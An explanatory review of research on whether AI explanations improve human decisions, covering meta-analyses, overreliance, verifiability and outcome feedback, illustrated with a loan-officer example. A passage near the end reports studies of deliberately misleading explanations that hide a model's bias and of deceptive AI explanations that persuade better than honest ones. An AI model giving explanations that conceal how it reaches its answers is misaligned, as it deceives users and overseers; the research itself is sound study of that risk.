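*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them used classification tasks and scored each decision as correct or incorrect. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but better than people given advice without explanations by only 0.09 (7,706 participants).

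These figures are standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose loan officers working alone judge 65% of applications correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An improvement of 0.52 would raise their average to about 70%. An improvement of 0.09 would add less than one percentage point, and the average officer with explanations would outscore about 54% of officers who had only advice.

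Dividing by the spread of scores lets researchers combine tasks that are scored differently, but it makes the result depend partly on the length of the test. Luck affects a score on 20 cases more than a score on 100, so scores on the shorter test vary more, and the same gain of two percentage points produces a smaller standardised difference. A standardised difference of 0.09 therefore doesn't correspond to the same number of percentage points on every task.

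Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which covered only nine articles. Explained advice beat no help by 0.59 and unexplained advice by 0.07, though the second difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results were similar even though the two analyses defined explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag allowed confidence scores in the group without explanations.

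Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. The interval for explained versus unexplained advice ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so adding explanations to a new system could bring a substantial gain or a substantial loss. The largest gain in their sample came from an experiment on type 1 diabetes by van der Waa and colleagues. The largest loss came from work by Alufaisan and colleagues, who showed people decision rules alongside the AI's predictions.

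Results in the medical reviews are similarly mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness*, explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, had no effect in 6 and made it worse in 2. The imaging review again reports better results, with positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. Most of those studies, however, used measures such as accuracy before and after clinicians received help, so the benefit of the AI's advice may be counted as a benefit of the explanations. In one of them, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. Counting studies this way also gives a tiny experiment as much weight as a large one.

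Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero, because extra corrections and extra mistakes may cancel out, as in the earlier example of 100 loans. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. If most of the studies that Haag pooled report only overall accuracy, we can't tell from them how often this happens.

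### Study quality and types of explanation

Even the gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. Some researchers had not explained how they assigned people to groups, some had excluded participants after assigning them, and some had published no analysis plan in advance. Haag was lenient about missing plans, rating a study as low-risk if that was the only concern.

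Seventeen of the 33 studies had a low risk of bias. Among those that compared explained with unexplained advice, the benefit of explanations was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The benefit was 0.11 in studies with some concerns about bias and 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. Differences this large between the three groups are unlikely to arise by chance, so poor methods have probably inflated the overall average.

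In studies with a low risk of bias, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from −0.04 to 0.14. This is consistent with no effect or a small benefit, but makes a large average benefit unlikely. The benefit of explained advice over no help was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), so poor methods do not account for it.

Designers might hope that the average is low because some types of explanation work and others don't. Haag compared three:

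- Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 over unexplained advice.
- Example-based explanations improved it by 0.07.
- Counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02.

Only the result for feature attributions was statistically significant on its own. The differences between the three types were well within what chance could produce, so this does not show that feature attributions are the best choice. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could easily be as good as feature attributions, or worse than no explanation.

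Haag suggests that performance depends on whether an explanation suits the task. A counterfactual may help a loan officer advise an applicant on how to qualify, but slow her down when she only has to sort applications into good and bad risks. This is plausible and would explain why the broad types of explanation do not differ reliably, but it remains a hypothesis because the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation fitted its task. Haag also could not test whether explanations work better when they describe the model correctly, since most of the studies did not report the necessary measures.

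### A stricter test

None of these comparisons includes the AI working alone. Showing that the officer makes better decisions with the help of the bank's AI system is a weak argument for involving her if the system makes better decisions without her.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, included only experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever had done better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

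An example from Vaccaro and colleagues shows why their test is harder to pass than Haag's. When Cabrera and colleagues asked people to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. If an explanation had raised the joint score to 71%, it would have counted as an improvement over unexplained advice in Haag's analysis. But it would have failed Vaccaro and colleagues' test, because people with the AI would still have done worse than the AI alone.

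People and an AI can do better together than either does alone when the people are good at the task. In another of Cabrera's experiments, people classified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their sample, where the combination beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI (an effect size of 0.46) and fell short when the AI was stronger (an effect size of -0.54). They suggest this is because people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

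The stricter test is not always the right one. It uses the scores to identify the better performer, but a bank has to choose before it has them. The law may also require a human decision, or a person may catch a few disastrous errors that barely affect average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a comparison with people alone is appropriate in such cases.

Their result is also weaker evidence about explanations than about the value of combining people with AI, because they compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and these could differ in many other ways. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of an explanation much better.

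Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The overall pattern was the same:

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice against no help | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
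| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained against unexplained advice | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
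| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The new analysis did differ on explanations. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This could mean that explanations from generative models are more useful, perhaps because they contain facts and arguments that help with the task. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments. They report the link only for gains over people alone, not for performance against the better of people alone and AI alone.

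### Experiments that tell participants too little

A more basic objection is that many experiments do not give people the information they need to decide well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational participant could have used the information provided to work out the best decision, meaning the one with the highest expected score. That participant would need to know the available choices, how the researchers will score them, and enough about the cases and the AI to estimate the probability of each outcome.

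In an invented loan task, a model flags 80% of the applicants who will default and 20% of those who would repay. If 10 applicants in 100 default, the model flags 8 of them and 18 who would repay, so a flagged applicant has a 31% chance of defaulting (8/26). If 50 in 100 default, it flags 40 of them and 10 who would repay, so the chance is 80% (40/50). A participant who earns a bonus for each correct prediction should predict that a flagged applicant will repay in the first case and default in the second, although the model and its flag are the same.

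The right decision also depends on the payoffs. If a default costs the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, the officer should refuse any applicant with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting, including the applicant at 31%. Participants who know neither the default rate nor the payoffs have to guess, and their guesses may differ from the researchers' assumptions.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39, and in all of them the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some. Payment was also often a problem, since only 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers.

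The objection applies to claims about overreliance. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the officer alone is right 65% of the time, and she cannot tell which advice is wrong. Her best policy is to follow all of it, including the wrong advice. A researcher who scores her against the outcomes will then record an overreliance rate of 100%, which accurately describes what she did but is not evidence that she reasoned badly.

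The objection does not invalidate randomised comparisons. Hullman and colleagues say that if people randomly assigned to receive AI advice are more accurate than those without it, researchers can conclude that the advice caused the improvement, even if nobody told the participants the scoring rule. The same reasoning applies to explanations. Haag's estimates of 0.52 and 0.09 are therefore still valid as averages of what happened in the experiments, subject to the problems of study quality. The finding that people with AI usually scored below the better of the person or AI alone is also still valid as a description of their performance.

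It is less clear why people performed poorly. Many participants may have lacked the facts that would have made the explanations useful, so a small effect does not show that people are too lazy or too credulous to use explanations, or how much explanations could help people who had those facts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint after sorting the 2024 studies by whether participants received outcome feedback. An experienced loan officer, for example, usually has some idea of how many applicants default and what a default costs, so explanations might help her more than they helped the average participant, but the pooled figures cannot show whether they would.

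## Why can an explanation make people trust a wrong answer?

Most explanation methods give reasons for whatever answer the AI gives. If the loan system wrongly recommends approval, its explanation highlights the items in the file that favour approval, so the officer reads a case for the wrong decision. Sometimes the reasons look odd enough for her to notice the error, but sometimes they persuade her, and she makes a worse decision than she would have with the recommendation alone.

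### Experiments with an AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the earlier studies reporting gains from explanations had used AIs more accurate than the people they advised. Anything that makes people follow a better AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they follow it blindly. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

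Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighted words. For the LSAT, it was a short argument, which one of the researchers had prepared for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Participants learned the correct answer after each case, and on the reviews they could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI's score.

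Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

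Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and relied on it less after seeing a few.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested directly whether difficulty matters. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, with advice from a model. About half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI:

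difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five options. A biography counted as easy if it scored below 0.25, meaning more than 80% of people chose the same profession, and as hard if it scored above 0.5, meaning fewer than 60% did.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hard ones people with highlights agreed more often. The trend was statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), so the benefit on easy cases is better supported than the harm on hard ones. Even on the easiest biographies, people made more mistakes with the model's wrong advice than with no advice, whether or not they saw highlights.

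If the pattern holds for loans, explanations would help the officer least on the files where she most wants a second opinion.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Participants in these experiments were online workers, but in 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

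| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations that marked regions of the X-ray recovered about 2.3 of those points. The confidence interval for that recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could easily be zero. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were shown this evidence but mostly did not act on it.

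These explanations failed as the safeguard that regulatory guidance had hoped for, but unlike those Bansal and colleagues studied, they did not make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Explanations may also add little when the model is good. In the neurosurgery study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 surgeons reached 87.7% accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and did not do significantly better with explanations.

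### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o and was always correct. One group saw explanations that matched the advice, and another saw explanations that described features of the wrong style. Afterwards everyone described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

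| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 44.7% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

People who saw incorrect explanations did worse than those who saw correct ones while they had the AI's help (p = 0.021). They also did worse afterwards, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.085). They described the architectural styles significantly less well than people who had received advice without explanations. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, because people retained the wrong reasons. Still, this group classified more buildings correctly afterwards than people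 who had never had AI support.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. The evidence is weak, because trust was only slightly higher with either kind of explanation than with advice alone, by two to four points with 40 people in each group. They also read the mistakes people made with incorrect explanations as a sign of overreliance. That seems backwards, because the advice was always right and every mistake came from rejecting it. If anything, the incorrect explanations put people off good advice.

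### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may accept a wrong answer because they treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, without weighing the explanation's content.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for this effect in an experiment on car prices. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs to make it wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw feature attributions. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the twelve cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

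Participants then rated how transparent and how competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. In the statistical model that Matschak and colleagues fitted, perceived transparency was linked to harmful switches in three ways:

- Directly, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.255).
- They also thought it more competent, which went with more harmful switches (+0.211).
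- They held it more responsible for the outcome, which also went with more harmful switches (+0.217).

The sum is +0.173, so people who felt they could see how the AI worked were more likely overall to switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. None of the three links was significant for helpful switches.

This is a plausible account of why explanations have mixed effects, but the experiment does not establish it. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they only measured feelings of transparency, trust and responsibility, and did so after the task. Someone who had followed the AI all along might therefore have rated it more highly afterwards. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which is within the range of chance for 200 people.

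Empty explanations offer a cleaner test because they have the form of an explanation but no information. An example would be "We recommend approval because our algorithm assessed this application." Psychologists call such statements placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts that Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in research on everyday requests, where people accepted uninformative excuses if the inconvenience was small. Langer's team proposed that people examine the content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

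Eiband, Buschek and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). One group used a nutrition recommender with no explanations, one with empty explanations and one with real ones. People trusted the recommender about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But with about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed quite a large difference.

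Other experiments point the other way:

- *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared good explanations with random ones. Neither kind raised people's stated trust. Explanations lowered it for the most accurate classifier, and people distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation came with it.
- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.
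- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI than when it gave no explanation.

People do not trust an answer just because it comes with an explanation. They notice when the reasons are nonsense, at least on subjects they know something about, but flaws in a fluent explanation of an unfamiliar subject are harder to spot.

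### Longer explanations and confidence

Language models can write at length about anything, including a wrong answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects readers. Across its experiments, 301 people read language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most did not know enough to answer the exam questions themselves.

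People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities, which readers did not see, would have ranked 75% to 78% of such pairs correctly, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

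Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Each increase in length made people more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figure for ranking pairs was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons.

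Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as they should. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings tracked the model's accuracy better. Their own answers did not improve, though, probably because people who suspected an answer was wrong still didn't know the right one. The models are now old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right, but the finding about length is about readers, who have changed less than the models.

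Longer explanations do not always raise trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People trusted an agent less when they were given a full explanation of its behaviour than when they were given none. Shorter explanations, which said why the agent had done one thing rather than another, did better. The researchers speculate that the full explanations were too long or complex. A complete trace of an agent's reasoning may tire readers even if a hundred words of fluent prose would impress them.

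### The feeling of having understood

People often think they understand a mechanism better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil showed this with everyday objects such as zips and bicycles. Participants felt they knew how these worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail.

Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with AI explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that users consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that these users felt they understood the model but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. A loan officer who has read fifty explanations mentioning income may feel she knows how the system treats income, yet be unable to say what it would do with an applicant whose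 income is high but irregular.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) suggests where the feeling comes from. People understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but misjudged what those explanations left out. For example, a list of the most important features is easy to read but doesn't specify how the features combine, and readers may fill that in for themselves.

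These studies show that people can feel they understand when they do not, but not that this feeling causes them to accept wrong answers, because none of these results concerns what people did with bad advice. The car-price experiment offers some evidence against that effect, since the direct link between perceived transparency and harmful switches was negative. The illusion could still make people less inclined to check answers.

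### The effort of checking

An explanation helps someone catch an error only if they compare the explanation with the case and with what they know. Few people seem to do this. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information. Among the sampled replies from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

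People may fail to check an AI's answer because they are unwilling or unable to. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the unwillingness by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. In the biography experiment, people seem to have been unable to check. The hard biographies took no more work to read than the easy ones, but were hard because several professions fitted. Someone who cannot decide between surgeon and physician has nothing to compare the highlighted words with, so more effort would not have helped much.

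Matschak and colleagues propose that shifting responsibility to the AI could also weaken the motive to check. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of people's tendency to over-rely on automated advice and concluded that explanations are often not enough to prevent it. They found it more promising to get people to put effort into checking the advice. Failure to check has more behavioural evidence behind it than the other proposed mechanisms. It is also compatible with them, since an officer who is impressed by an explanation has less reason to test it.

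### Explanations that hide a flaw

In all these cases, a sufficiently careful and knowledgeable reader could in principle have done better. But care and knowledge are not enough if the explanation leaves out what the reader would object to.

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants from those postcodes, 95 have low incomes, and of 100 applicants from elsewhere, 5 do. Someone explains the model with the rule "refuse applicants with low incomes". The rule matches the model's decision for 190 of the 200 applicants, or 95%, although the model never uses income. A loan officer who reads the rule will think the model is sensible, and however closely she reads it, she will not learn about the postcodes.

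An explanation has high fidelity if its outputs usually match the model's, but it may still not be faithful to how the model reaches them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that high-fidelity explanations can hide a model's biases because features are correlated. They built explanations that favoured features users considered relevant and omitted those users would find objectionable. These explanations misled people with expertise in law and criminal justice into trusting a problematic model.

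This experiment tested deliberate deception, so it does not show how often ordinary explanation methods hide flaws by accident. But a developer who wants a model approved has a motive to choose the explanation that reviewers will like. Written explanations can mislead people too. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding in its title, and also that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

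In the clinicians' experiment, the explanations showed the flaw and people still followed the model, so honest explanations are not enough either.

### Do long experiments make people careless?

These results may be due more to the design of the experiments than to the explanations. Participants often work through dozens of similar cases in one sitting, and they may stop paying attention and accept whatever the AI suggests. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this by giving 47 people 50 biographies in ten blocks of five, with one wrong AI prediction in each block. Some people did all the blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks. In each group, only some people saw explanations.

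In three of the four groups, people followed wrong predictions more often as they went on. The share who did so rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, and people also spent less time on each biography. Long sessions do not seem to be the cause, because people in short sessions followed wrong predictions more often on average. The only group that did not get worse had short sessions and no explanations.

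With about a dozen people per group, these differences could easily be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. Acceptance could also rise because people come to trust an AI that is usually right, and the experiment cannot separate that from boredom.

Boredom alone cannot explain what Bansal and colleagues found, because their participants reviewed the same number of cases with and without explanations. Boredom could still make explanations more harmful if tired people skim the highlights instead of reading the text. But people also followed wrong advice in the car-price task, which had only twelve cases, and in the clinicians' task, which had nine. A loan officer with forty files to clear by evening also works through a long run of similar cases, so if long runs do make people careless, the finding applies to her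 too.

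## When do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations seem to help people catch an AI's errors when they make its answer much easier to check and people have a reason to check it. Most explanations that researchers have tested do little to make checking easier, which may be why they rarely improve decisions.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance results from a choice, not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. In their account, people either rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the AI's answer. People weigh the effort against the benefit, often without noticing. For example, few people send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss without reading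 it, because reading takes seconds and a mistake would be embarrassing.

A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking will reveal the error, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c* is the cost of the effort.

Suppose that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a missed error costs the loan officer $1, and checking always reveals an error. Checking a case then saves her 10 cents on average. It costs her 15 cents of effort without an explanation and 5 cents with one. Over 100 cases, her options are:

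| What the officer does | Effort | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the advice | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Checks everything without explanations | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Checks everything with explanations | $5 | $0 | $5 |

Explanations make checking worthwhile for her, and she catches all ten errors. Without them, she does better to accept everything, including the errors.

Small changes to the numbers can undo this benefit. If the explanation cut the cost of checking only to 12 cents, she still wouldn't check, because checking would cost more than it saved. If checking with the explanation revealed only four errors in ten, it would cost 5 cents a case and save 4. And if the AI improved to be wrong in only 4% of cases, she would stop checking even with good explanations and miss all the remaining errors.

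The officer also has to act on her own estimate of the AI's error rate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe models of reliance in which people consider how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A fluent explanation could therefore make checking easier and still lead the officer to check less. If it convinced her that the AI was wrong in 4% of cases when the true figure was 10%, she would stop checking even though checking was worthwhile. She would also stop if a bad loan cost the bank $1 but her only 20 cents.

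### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

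On easy mazes (10 squares by 10) and medium ones (25 by 25), people who saw the route with the AI's suggestion accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw only the suggestion. On hard mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The route saved them a great deal of work on hard mazes but little on mazes they could solve at a glance.

The second experiment replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, left, up, right", which did no better than giving no explanation. The directions described the same route, so anyone who traced them would have run into the same wall, but tracing them took much more effort. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, not just the information in the explanation.

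In a small exploratory experiment, the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. The 10-cent bonus in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment had no detectable effect, perhaps because people can solve a maze by trying harder but can't work out that way whether two strangers want to meet again.

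The last experiment measured how much participants valued explanations by how many credits they gave up for them. Participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. They valued a drawn route about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that the reviews may have been too easy for people to need help, and the arguments about LSAT questions may have been too hard to follow. This fits the results, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, since nobody measured how much effort those tasks took.

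The maze explanations were also unusually good because they made every error visible. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot necessarily tell from common explanation methods, such as feature attributions, whether a prediction is true.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Explanations that highlight words in a review take almost no effort to read, but they rarely help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, while a person making a decision needs to know whether the answer is right. According to the paper, explanations let people and AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

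They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding a way through a maze may mean trying every path, while checking a proposed route only means following that route. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but an invalid one does not prove that it has none.

Small changes to the question can also make an explanation useless. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. A route to the exit the AI recommends does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would.

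Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let people verify the answer on one task but not on another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects but goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader has to read the whole review to catch the error.

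Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanations allowed verification:

| Did the explanations allow verification? | Tasks | Did people and AI together beat either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. Whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement, and they say it is a matter of degree. Four of the five successes also shared a type of task, question answering, and the fifth was the maze.

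If people can verify answers, even an inaccurate AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on only 10% of images, with explanations that let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time on her own would accept the AI's correct answers and judge the other 90% herself, which would raise her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Someone who is right 50% of the time on her own would reach 55%.

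An explanation that does not let people verify an AI's answer can sometimes still expose an error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. But Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis, and at best has to start the diagnosis again.

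Loan decisions are a hard case for this theory. One applicant may repay and another with an identical file may default, so no explanation can let a loan officer verify that a particular applicant will repay. An explanation could still help the officer check the facts behind the advice, for instance by linking the income figure to the payslip it came from. The officer could then catch a misread payslip, but not a model that misjudges self-employed applicants.

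### Learning from outcomes

An explanation that doesn't let someone verify an answer might still help them learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Suppose the officer sees that a refusal depended mainly on irregular income, and later learns that the applicant would have repaid. After several such cases, she may start to doubt refusals of that kind. To learn this, she needs to know the outcomes as well as the explanations.

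Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in 74 studies. Vaccaro and colleagues had already found that people working with AI in these studies usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Participants typically did a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over time.

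The analysis compared the joint performance of people and AI with whichever did better alone, so a negative number means that the combination was worse:

| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | Difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse performance than the better partner achieved alone. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but the interval included zero. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between explanations with and without feedback at 0.60, with a 97% probability that it is greater than zero. When the AI gave no explanations, they found no evidence that feedback mattered.

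None of the 74 studies varied whether people received feedback, so all of this evidence comes from comparing experiments that may also have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave participants feedback, but their AI was also no better than its users, and human-AI combinations tend to do better in that case anyway. Even with feedback, their explanations did not improve overall accuracy.

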